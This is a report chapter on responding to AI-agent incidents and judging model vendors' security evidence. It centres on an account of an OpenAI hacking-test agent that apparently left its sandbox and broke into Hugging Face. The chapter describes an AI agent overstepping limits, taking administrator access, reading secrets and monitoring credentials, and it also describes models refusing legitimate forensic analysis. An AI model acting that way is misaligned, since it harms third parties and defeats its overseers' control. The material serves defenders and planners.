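They are much weaker for a service that customers need every day and that staff cannot perform themselves. Financial firms in the EU also have less choice, because DORA requires them to plan an exit from the IT suppliers behind their critical work. Even in these cases, the company can limit the extra exposure by giving the second supplier only the tasks that need a backup and sending it no real data outside tests and drills.

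## July to October 2026: two break-ins and what they taught incident planners

A company can lose the use of a model during a break-in even when the lab that provides it is running normally. This happened to the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, after an AI agent got into its production systems. When the security team asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, the models refused much of the work.

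Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, did not identify who was running the agent because the company did not know. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agent was its own. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models had left their test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers.

### How Hugging Face responded

The agent was inside Hugging Face from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, co-founder Thomas Wolf told Reuters (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). Hugging Face detected it from a combination of signals, using an AI model that reads security alerts and tries to separate real trouble from daily noise. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, wrote that the agent's early probing had set off only weak alerts, each too minor to bring in a person. The company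 has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

Hugging Face began containment by closing the flaws the agent had used and removing it from the affected machines. It also rotated credentials, which means cancelling the passwords and keys an intruder may have read and issuing new ones. A program that uses a cancelled key stops working until someone installs the replacement, and a company that issues new keys while the intruder can still read them has to start again. Hugging Face replaced the keys it knew the agent had touched, then began replacing others as a precaution. Evidence that this worked came on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and sent a warning. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

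According to Lee, the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agent had scattered code from its test exercises across the machines, and nobody could tell this code from rootkits, hidden programs that give an intruder lasting control. Responders have to understand everything an intruder did to a machine before they can repair it, but they only need a copy they trust to replace it.

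The agent went from access to one machine to administrator rights over several groups of servers in under 13 hours, but it took little data. It downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The cryptographer Bruce Schneier's post *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) records that the only customer content the agent reached was five datasets that seem to relate to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models its users download.

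### When OpenAI knew

Hugging Face told the public about the break-in four days before OpenAI told Hugging Face who was behind it. The OpenAI dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity from a hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 to 7 July | | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server, make repairs and resume testing |
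| 11 to 13 July | The agent is inside; staff detect and contain it | |
| 16 July | Announces the break-in, having reported it to law enforcement | |
| 17 July | | Asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | | An alert leads staff to the hacking test, and they begin to stop it |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Contacts Hugging Face about the credentials, works out that its models were responsible and says so |
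| 21 July | | Tells the public |

Published accounts of when OpenAI knew its own agent was responsible differ less than they seem to. Reuters' sources said that staff spotted clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and that OpenAI understood its agent's role only after the announcement of 16 July. That fits OpenAI's dates. IANS's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Exposes a Blind Spot in Agent Monitoring* (2026) says OpenAI worked it out on 16 July, which would mean that the lab waited four days to tell its victim. IANS seems to have misread the Reuters report it cites. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts the customer query on 16 July instead of the 17th, a difference that hardly matters. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not say what they were.

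The main dispute is over what OpenAI should have noticed earlier. Jake Williams, an adviser quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called the failure to add monitoring after the first signs "nothing short of negligence". In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event. Researchers found no sign that the probing led to a breach.

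OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. Hindsight is a fair defence for May, when the agents were behaving oddly without visible harm, but a much weaker one for July. Staff knew by 5 July that agents had taken over an internal server, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI's problem may not be unusual. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also broke into real systems during testing.

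The query of 17 July is the most useful entry in the table for other companies. OpenAI's staff, who were testing AI agents' hacking abilities that month, had just read that an unknown AI agent had hacked Hugging Face. They asked whether OpenAI was among the victims.

### Why the models refused

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. To reconstruct an attack, an analyst gives the model the attacker's commands and code and asks what they do. A criminal who wanted to reuse the code would send much the same request, so a safety filter that has only the text may not be able to tell the two apart. Fable 5 had returned to sale two weeks earlier with a stricter filter, which may have added to the problem. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab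 Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

The log held more than 17,000 recorded actions, but most had failed and an analyst could filter them out early. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things* reports that the team used AI to rebuild its timelines in about a day, work that once took three or four. Saving a few days matters a great deal while an intruder might still be inside, but a skilled team could have done the job without a model.

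Confidentiality may be a stronger reason than speed to keep the analysis in-house. Cyber Security News points out that attack records contain working passwords, customer identifiers and details of internal systems. An analyst who pastes them into an outside service at night transfers company data without approval from anyone with authority over it. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so it sent none of this data out.

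The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises companies to vet an open-weight model in advance and keep it in reserve. The evidence for this advice is one incident and Lee's report that he met the same refusals in his own testing. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had the skill to run GLM-5.2 at short notice and a commercial reason to praise it.

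Another answer is to get permission from the labs beforehand. OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to its program for vetted defenders only after the attack. Anthropic's Defense Access now covers such work, but its two-day target for a decision is far too slow during a break-in. An approved company also still depends on the lab, whose automated monitoring might suspend its account for suddenly sending attack code. A large company can reasonably prepare both options. A small one should apply for vetted access, which takes little effort, and ask the response firm it would call whether that firm has its own model.

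After installing the reserve model, the team can test it on the records of an old incident that they already understand, including real malicious code. The model should have no tools or internet connection, because text written by the attacker could contain planted instructions. It should also cite the log entry behind every statement, because models invent things and, in this case, the attacker's records were full of an agent's commentary, some of it false. Staff can then check a random sample of 300 entries, which takes five hours at a minute each. If all 300 are right, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

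### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Futurism reported that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool that belonged to Binance.

Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool was the only novelty and that the other steps needed no AI. In his view, the change was that the victim had AI, and it mattered little whether the attacker did. This doesn't show that the tool played a minor part in the theft, since one new step may make an old scheme work. But his argument is useful to a company that spends heavily on spotting AI-written attacks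 and has never asked what a stranger could do with its own AI assistant.

Joshua Wright, a SANS instructor, similarly found no new technique in the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI calls the incident unprecedented, and Rich Mogull, the Cloud Security Alliance's chief analyst, thinks the swarm was new, with many agents trying everything at once without a schedule. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned on the same panel against writing strategy in a panic. He described the July incident as a failure of testing and containment, which engineers can fix.

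These views are compatible, and together they imply that most of an existing incident response plan still holds. The parts that need rewriting are those that assume the attacker works at human speed or is someone other than the company itself.

### Deciding when odd behaviour is an incident

Much of the early advice comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). It appeared eleven days after Hugging Face's announcement and drew on the response team's account and a call with nearly 700 security officers. More than 50 people contributed, and hundreds of security officers reviewed it. That makes it a good record of professional opinion, but nobody has yet measured whether its recommendations work. Some contributors sell AI security products or training, and Lee, a co-author, told readers to discount his enthusiasm. It also came out a month before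 OpenAI's technical report, so it lacks the full story of the missed signals.

That story shows why a plan needs severity levels for agents. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff knew which test the suspicious activity came from but had to judge on the spot whether it was bad enough to stop. OpenAI is now writing down which behaviours require escalation and how to respond to each, and IANS recommends that its clients do the same. A company might set its levels like this.

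| Level | What the agent has done | Who hears, and how soon | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Tried something outside its task, and a control blocked it | Its owner and the security team, the same day | Keeps running under closer watch |
| Serious | Got round a control, scanned the network, used a credential nobody gave it, or kept retrying a blocked action | The security lead on call, within 15 minutes | On-call staff suspend it and cancel its credentials |
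| Critical | Reached another organization's systems, customer records or money | The security officer, the lawyers and the chief executive, within an hour | On-call staff stop every agent that shares its credentials, and others on the same model if the cause is unclear |

OpenAI's June alert was about a scan of its internal network, so under these rules the on-call staff would have suspended the test without debate.

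Strict levels cause false alarms. If a company has 200 agents and each crosses the line for "serious" once every 100 days, staff will suspend two agents a day, and someone will soon raise the threshold to reduce the interruptions. It helps to test the rules on a month of old logs before switching them on. Staff also need to compare alerts across runs of the same agent, because a refused login that means little once matters much more when it recurs in 40 consecutive runs.

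Planted decoys give a much clearer signal. A security team can leave a fake password or server where no legitimate program has any reason to use it, and treat any use as serious. Lee's account of the post-mortem strongly recommends decoys because an agent can't easily tell them from the real thing.

### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Responders needed part of that time to work out what the alert meant. Any plan has to allow time for that, but it can prevent delays from waiting for permission. The post-mortem recommends giving each agent a named owner and settling in advance who has the authority to shut it down.

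A sensible rule is that anyone on call may stop an agent, but only the security lead and the business owner together may restart it. Stopping a purchasing agent unnecessarily creates a few hours of manual work, far less harm than could result from wrongly leaving it running. The rule needs exceptions for agents that are dangerous to stop, such as one that screens payments for fraud, and the plan should include how people will take over their work. If the intruder is an agent run by someone outside the company, the company cannot shut it down and has to cut connections and replace keys, as Hugging Face did.

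Responders also need a way to communicate that the intruder cannot monitor. OpenAI's timeline shows that the agents had obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging service. A printed list of phone numbers is an inexpensive precaution.

Switching off an agent can destroy the record of what it did, particularly if it runs on a temporary machine that is deleted when the job ends. The company should therefore copy the records continuously to a store the agent cannot reach. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects regulators, insurers and courts to ask which system took an action, under whose authority, and whether the company can reconstruct what happened. The following records would let the company answer these questions.

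| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Prompts, including the operator's standing instructions | Whether anyone asked for what the agent did |
| Every tool call, with its time and result | What it actually did, including failed attempts |
| Exact model version and settings | Whether anyone can reproduce the behaviour; a general name such as "latest" is useless here |
| Documents, mail and web pages it read | Whether a stranger planted an instruction |
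| Credentials used and permissions held at the time | How far it could have gone |
| Approvals given by people | Which decisions were human |

Zero data retention makes this harder, because any records the customer didn't save are gone. The records may also end up in court. The Cloud Security Alliance lists legal discovery, in which the other side in a lawsuit can demand documents, among the unresolved questions. OpenAI's outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, worked for its lawyers. Companies often use this arrangement to try to keep experts' findings confidential, though it doesn't always work.

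### Telling the people who need to know

Companies need a longer contact list for an AI incident than most expect, with an out-of-hours security contact at each lab, cloud provider and important supplier. Someone has to call each one once a year to check that the number is answered. OpenAI and Hugging Face established that they were investigating the same incident only when they compared credentials on 20 July, and neither could have established this alone. OpenAI also found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services, whose operators had to learn about it from OpenAI. Lowenstein Sandler suggests asking suppliers whether their contracts require them to notify the customer when an incident that began elsewhere on a shared platform affects it.

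The SEC's disclosure deadline runs from when a listed company judges an incident material, so the plan should have someone record when that judgment was made and by whom. Thompson Coburn (2026) lists the legal and privacy staff's tasks, including notification duties, obligations to third parties and dealings with law enforcement. If a lab's model breaks into a company, none of the AI laws described earlier sets a deadline for the lab to tell that company, a gap relevant to the later argument over mandatory incident reporting.

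Hugging Face's statement, published within days while the company was still investigating, is a good example of how to disclose an incident early. It said that Hugging Face did not know which model had driven the attack, and guessed that it was either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight one. The attack actually came from a lab's own test, run with the usual refusals turned down. Hugging Face had nothing to retract because it had labelled its guesses as guesses.

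### Who is liable for an agent's break-in

Nobody has settled who is responsible when an agent breaks into a stranger's systems without a person telling it to. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a graduate student's program that disabled a large part of the early internet in 1988, as another experiment that escaped the lab. The comparison is limited because Morris released his program on purpose and misjudged how fast it would spread, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its models contained. The statute generally requires intentional access, and it is unclear whose intention would count.

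Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That helps OpenAI more against a criminal charge than a civil claim, because carelessness is enough for negligence. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July would be the obvious evidence of carelessness. Foley Hoag's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* asks whether laws written for human attackers can deal with such cases, a question no court has answered.

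An ordinary company could face the same question. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that a firm's agents can harm suppliers, partners and "complete strangers who never agreed to your risk decisions". Saul Ewing's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident* advises customers to seek contract terms that require the AI vendor to contain its systems and cover damage they do to third parties. Large customers may get such terms, but most customers will not. Existing terms can instead put responsibility on the customer, as OpenAI's conditions for its security program do for whatever happens under the customer's credentials. A contract also doesn't protect strangers who haven't signed it.

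Insurance is the more practical protection, but its coverage is also uncertain. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) asks whether insurers will treat a model-driven intrusion as an ordinary cyber event, since the Hugging Face case seemed to involve no data theft, ransom demand or encryption. OpenAI later reported that the agents did copy private code, which weakens the example, but the question remains for an agent that strays into a system and only reads its contents. Vorys, another law firm, recommends checking cyber, professional liability and directors' policies for gaps between them.

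Before the next renewal, a security officer can ask the insurer in writing, "If our own agent enters another company's system without instruction, does the policy pay for that company's losses, our investigation and our legal defence?" The incident plan should say who notifies the insurer, and on what day, since late notice can give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim.

### A rehearsal: the attacker is your own agent

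The Cloud Security Alliance proposes holding a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented incident, within the quarter. Its suggested scenarios include a company's own agent attacking a third party, a model that refuses to help with forensics, and several incidents at once. Lowenstein Sandler usefully suggests that the company should not know at first that the activity came from its own systems. All of this fits into one three-hour session.

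The invented company is a wholesaler whose AI agent logs in to 60 suppliers' websites to check prices and place routine orders. Only the facilitator knows that the agent found a supplier employee's password in an old shared file and, without being told to, used it over a weekend to read the supplier's unpublished prices. The players are the analyst on call, the security officer, a lawyer, the purchasing manager who is responsible for the agent, and whoever handles the press and the insurance.

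| Time | What the facilitator reveals | What a good team does |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A supplier announces that an automated program broke into its ordering system | Asks whether the program could be the wholesaler's own, as well as whether its data is affected |
| 0:20 | The supplier's list of suspicious network addresses includes one of the wholesaler's | Rates the incident critical; the analyst stops the agent without calling a meeting |
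| 0:40 | The purchasing manager objects that 200 orders are due today | Keeps the agent off and moves the urgent orders to people |
| 1:00 | The usual hosted model refuses to analyse 6,000 log entries | Switches to the reserve model; at a minute each, reading them by hand would take 100 hours |
| 1:30 | The logs show the borrowed password, but not which model version was running on the first day | Tells the lawyer what it can prove and what it cannot |
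| 2:00 | The supplier's lawyer calls, and then a journalist | Lets one named person speak, and notifies the insurer |
| 2:30 | Malware appears on a warehouse computer, apparently unrelated | Splits the team and keeps both investigations going |

Staff should do two parts of the session for real. They should cancel the credentials of a test copy of the agent while someone times them, and they should give the reserve model real attack records, since a model that summarizes harmless text may still refuse to summarize those.

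The facilitator records how long it takes someone to ask whether the agent is the company's own. At OpenAI, three days passed between the customer query and the answer. If nobody asks within the first 20 minutes, the remedy is to add the question to the first page of the plan, next to the phone numbers.

The July agent was easy to catch because it repeated itself constantly and nobody had told it to avoid detection. The SANS panel recommends practising against an agent that does try to avoid detection. In a second session, the facilitator can leave out the supplier's announcement, start with three weak alerts spread over two weeks, and see whether anyone connects them.

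## August to December 2026: what proof a model vendor gives its customers

Vendor assurance should show a customer how likely a supplier is to fail before the customer signs a contract. In April 2025 Opet, the security chief of JPMorganChase, complained publicly that the usual evidence was not good enough. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025), he told companies that rent out software over the internet to give security at least as high a priority as launching new products. He asked for "continuous, demonstrable evidence that controls are working effectively" and thought annual compliance checks were not enough on their own.

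The bank's suppliers had suffered several incidents in the previous three years, and the bank had cut off some of the compromised ones. Opet gave the example of an AI calendar service with read-only access to a company's email. The service saves time, but whoever breaks into it can also read the email. He advised customers to reject such connections until suppliers offered something safer.

*Third-Party Risk Alarm* (Shashoua, 2025) reports that the letter was still causing a stir well after that spring's main security conference. A theft in August 2025 supported the letter's concerns. Thieves stole access tokens, the digital keys that let one program log in to another, from an AI chat tool called Drift and used them to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's investigators thought the theft could have reached more than 700 organizations. The following month the Cloud Security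 Alliance published a voluntary list of security features that business software should offer. Neither the letter nor the list obliges a supplier to do anything, and few customers have JPMorganChase's buying power, so most have to work with the evidence a vendor already produces.

### Audit reports and certificates

Security officers usually ask first for a SOC 2 report. An independent accounting firm writes it, the vendor pays for it, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. A Type I report covers whether the vendor's controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type II report covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For example, if a vendor claims to close the accounts of departing employees within 24 hours, the auditor picks a sample of former employees and checks when their accounts closed. The report lists each test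 and its result, and the opinion on the first pages can be favourable even if several tests listed later failed.

The vendor decides which systems the auditor examines and whether the audit covers availability, confidentiality, privacy or accurate processing in addition to security, which is required. OpenAI's audit report covers its developer interface and the business versions of ChatGPT. The break-in at Hugging Face started in an internal research test, which was probably outside that scope, so a customer could have read the report carefully without learning about the danger.

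ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited certification firm checks that the company identifies its information risks, chooses controls and reviews them. The firm returns every year until the certificate expires after three years. The certificate is only a page or two long, so customers learn much less from it than from a SOC 2 report. They can learn more by asking for the statement of applicability, in which the vendor lists the standard's controls and explains why it left any out.

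ISO 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same method to AI. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Auditors look for an AI policy, named responsibilities, and a procedure for assessing how a system might affect people. They don't test the models, so a certified lab could still sell a model that obeys instructions planted in an email.

### What these audits miss about the model

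An ordinary security audit examines how a company protects data and systems, but a model can misbehave even when those protections work. For example, Microsoft 365 had a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate during the months when EchoLeak, the flaw in Copilot, was open. An auditor testing the employee's login, file permissions and encrypted connection would have passed them all.

An auditor also learns less from sampling a model's behaviour than from sampling an ordinary control. A rule that blocks former employees works the same way every time, so 25 cases are good evidence about the next thousand. A model's behaviour depends on the wording of each request, and attackers look for wording that nobody tested. The vendor may also change the product between audits, as Anthropic did when it brought Fable 5 back with a stricter filter. Customers would notice such a change long before an annual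 report described it.

Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company benefits from a high figure, and the figure depends heavily on which incidents count as AI incidents. But few security people would dispute that standard controls are weak against such incidents.

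The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, introduced a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. Auditors review the vendor's policies, and testers attack the agent, for instance by trying to make it leak data or take an action it shouldn't. The testers repeat the attacks during the year, so the certificate depends partly on how the agent behaves. A buyer comparing two customer service agents would probably learn more from this certificate than from any other.

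The testers examine the vendor's agent only as the vendor set it up, but most of the danger comes from the mail, payment systems and permissions that the customer adds later. The startup also arranges insurance for agents that pass, so it has a reason to be strict, because failures cost insurers money, and a reason to pass many agents, because each one is a possible customer. The standard is too new to have a record of whether certified agents fail less often than others.

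### Questionnaires that get useful answers

Large customers also send vendors a security questionnaire, often a standard one such as the Cloud Security Alliance's, with a few hundred questions about passwords, backups and background checks on staff. The vendor's employees fill it in, and normally nobody verifies the answers. A lab with many thousands of business customers may just send a link to its document library.

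Yes-or-no questions are the main problem. "Do you test for prompt injection?" will get a yes from almost any lab. Questions that ask for a number, a date or a name are harder to answer emptily:

- Which exact model version will handle our requests, and how will we hear before it changes?
- In your latest test, how many planted instructions did that version obey, out of how many attempts, and with which safeguards switched on?
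- Which of your employees and suppliers can read our prompts, and what record do they leave when they do?
- In the past year, have your models reached any real system outside a test, and when did you tell its owner?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents of the kind described in the last question, so a flat denial from one of them would be informative. A customer with enough bargaining power can attach the answers to the contract, which makes a wrong answer a breach. The people filling in the form then usually take more care.

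### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a lab's published account of how it tested a new model and the results. It typically covers hacking ability, refusals, resistance to planted instructions and any strange behaviour the testers saw. For most customers it is the only routine evidence about the model itself. The lab chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish.

Anthropic has warned about the weakness of its own material. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes a research post in which the lab wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (an eval is a test of a model). Results can change with details such as whether the questions are multiple-choice. Single-question tests miss harm that builds up gradually, since a model may handle the first message well but go wrong by the fifth. A high refusal rate can also mislead,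 because a model that refuses every question about suicide scores well but fails to help people in a crisis.

Even a perfect score does not rule out successful attacks. If a system card reports that none of 1,000 planted instructions worked, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%, because a rate that low would produce no successes in 1,000 attempts about one time in twenty. At that rate, if a company's agent reads 100 messages a day that contain planted instructions, roughly two attacks a week would succeed. This assumes that real attackers do no better than the lab's testers, which is optimistic.

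Labs also publish risk reports arguing that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers February to July. A security blogger's commentary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights two admissions. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that nobody there noticed for eleven months. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but customers had no way to discover it themselves. An eleven-month failure in a safeguard that the lab watches closely is a reason to doubt safeguards that get less attention.

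A company reading such a report should consider its own possible losses, because Anthropic analyses harms far more severe than an agent deleting one customer's database. Much of the argument also concerns models working inside Anthropic. For outside use, the lab mainly argues that a catastrophe is less likely than in internal use.

### Government tests

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test frontier models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, often before release. Neither has a product to sell, and both can test things a private firm should not. Customers usually see only a summary in the system card or a short post from the institute, and the tests under the June executive order are classified. Governments choose the tests for national security purposes, so the tests rarely measure how often a model makes mistakes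 in routine work such as processing invoices.

Government tests sometimes produce evidence that a security officer can use. In August the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. The result therefore doesn't show how often the product on sale would do this, but it does show what the model may try when no outside control blocks it, which is a good argument for the network limits described earlier.

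### A worked case: METR reviews Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviews are the rarest kind of evidence. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, does most of the best-known ones. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It isn't wholly independent of the labs, though, because it needs the access and free use of models that they give it.

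*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Anthropic had argued that its models probably had no strong abilities they could hide from testers, that the misbehaviour it knew about would do little harm on average, and that severe misalignment it did not know about, affecting everything a model does, was very unlikely. If some of this was wrong, it argued, monitoring and closed environments inside the company would probably limit the damage. Anthropic named several things that could undermine the argument, including that models might recognize tests more often than it believes.

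METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but for a different reason. It relied mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. METR also saw examples, left out of the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a customer who read only that version would have had too good an impression of the monitoring.

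The reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says Anthropic's comments changed some of the wording but none of the conclusions. A customer has to take METR's word that the same would have been true of a harsher review.

METR had far more access for its next review, spending about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, which seems to have given it a firmer basis for its judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This time Anthropic used its right to redact.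 According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

Preparing for an outside review can also reveal problems. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had got into other organizations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, and staff found them in August only because they were assembling material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious. All four incidents happened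 in tests built by the same outside partner, so customers have reason to ask a lab about its suppliers.

If a reviewer trusts a model mostly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, that assurance weakens with every stronger model. A security officer can apply METR's reasoning by labeling each outside review with the model's name and the date it covers, and by giving the review much less weight once the company moves to a newer model. Anthropic has released several newer models since July. Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Those auditors could supply fresher evidence, but customers don't yet know what they will be able to read.

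### Contract terms, and who can get them

Because evidence only shows what a vendor was doing at some point in the past, a security officer needs a contract to govern what it does next. Apart from the suspension clauses discussed earlier, five contract terms deserve most of the officer's attention.

| Term | What a useful clause contains | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | No training on the customer's inputs and outputs, a retention period, and limits on who may read them | Nearly every business customer gets the ban on training; zero data retention takes approval |
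| Notice of model changes | A fixed period before the lab retires or replaces a named version | Developers get published retirement dates; longer periods go to large buyers |
| Incident notice | A deadline in hours, covering harm done by the lab's own models as well as stolen data | Standard terms often promise notice "without undue delay"; large or regulated buyers can get a deadline |
| Audit rights | A right to inspect, or to send an auditor, after a serious incident | Most customers get the SOC 2 report and nothing more |
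| Liability cap | A higher limit for data breaches | Large buyers; a common standard limit is the fees paid in the previous 12 months |

The standard liability cap is the easiest to underestimate. If a firm pays a lab €24,000 a year and a leak at the lab affects 50,000 of the firm's customers, notifying and supporting them at €10 each costs the firm €500,000, of which it can recover less than 5%. The firm is unlikely to negotiate a better cap, so it does better to keep its customer list out of the model.

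Regulation can give small buyers bargaining power they would otherwise lack. DORA requires EU financial firms to have the right to access, inspect and audit the IT suppliers that support their critical work. A lab that refuses cannot properly sell to them for that work, and several firms may share one audit. Most companies elsewhere have only their budget to bargain with. They can still find out what data a tool collects, where it goes, and which party is responsible for a leak, as lawyers quoted by the National Law Review recommend for AI security tools. The answers may rule a product out.

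### New York's guidance and the 58%

In August 2026 New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers licensed in the state, issued guidance that makes bank boards accountable for their suppliers' technology. *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (Pape, 2026) cites a survey in which only 58% of community and midsize banks had the right to audit their IT provider. Many could not say what software the provider runs. Within days the department acknowledged that a flaw in IT software had affected some of the companies it oversees (Pape, *New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms*, 2026).

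The survey asked about IT providers in general. Small banks often depend on one such company for their main systems and have dealt with it for years. Audit rights over an AI lab, which the bank may reach only through another supplier's product, are probably rarer. Even with audit rights, a community bank with a handful of IT staff could not send a team to examine OpenAI and would not know what to look for. It would learn more by asking its main provider to name every product that sends the bank's data to a model.

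A further letter on 10 September explains how firms should carry out the risk assessments that the state's cybersecurity regulation already requires. The department said the letter clarifies the regulation and adds no duties. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance On Risk Assessments* (2026) describes it as the seventh cybersecurity letter since January and predicts that examiners will use it as their standard, which would in practice give it much of the force of a rule.

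According to Mondaq's *New York State Department Of Financial Services Issues New Guidance*, firms should keep records that tie each risk to a control, and update their risk assessment at least yearly and after major developments such as frontier AI models. Sheppard's *Impact Of NYDFS Cyber Risk Guidance On Vendors, AI, And Quantum* (2026) adds that the department wants firms to consider not only whether a vendor has security measures, but also how much they rely on it, what data it can reach, and what happens if its service stops. State bank supervisors published their own framework for examining AI six days later, though each state decides whether to use it.

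*New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* (Pape, 2026) reports that the department also asked firms to find places where several critical functions depend on one provider, a question missing from its earlier vendor guidance. Such dependence is easy to miss with AI, because a bank's fraud screening, customer chatbot and programmers' assistant may come from three suppliers that all rent the same lab's model. Three clean SOC 2 reports would not reveal the shared model, because each auditor looks at one supplier.

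### What insurers ask and what they exclude

A cyber insurer loses money when a policyholder suffers a breach, so it has a reason to demand good evidence. National Law Review's *The Tightening Gate* lists the ordinary security measures that insurers already commonly require, including multi-factor login, offline backups, rehearsed incident plans and outside scans. An inaccurate answer on the application can let the insurer cancel the policy. About three-quarters of some 38,500 cyber claims closed in the US in 2024 ended without a payment. Insurers blame poor controls, misstatements and late notice for a substantial share of these, although many of the losses were probably smaller than the excess the customer had agreed to pay.

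Jeremiah Sahlberg, of the security consultancy Tevora, told Hinton (2026), in *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions*, that insurers now ask companies about their rules for using AI, their inventories of AI tools and how they evaluate the risks of those tools. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) reports that some underwriters want human oversight procedures, test results and model cards, which are short descriptions of a model by its maker.

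If the policy incorporates answers of this kind, the insurer may later treat them as promises and deny a claim because the company broke one. "A person reviews every AI decision" is a risky answer to sign because busy staff are likely to skip some reviews. The security officer should check the form before it goes out and limit the answers to what the company can prove from its logs.

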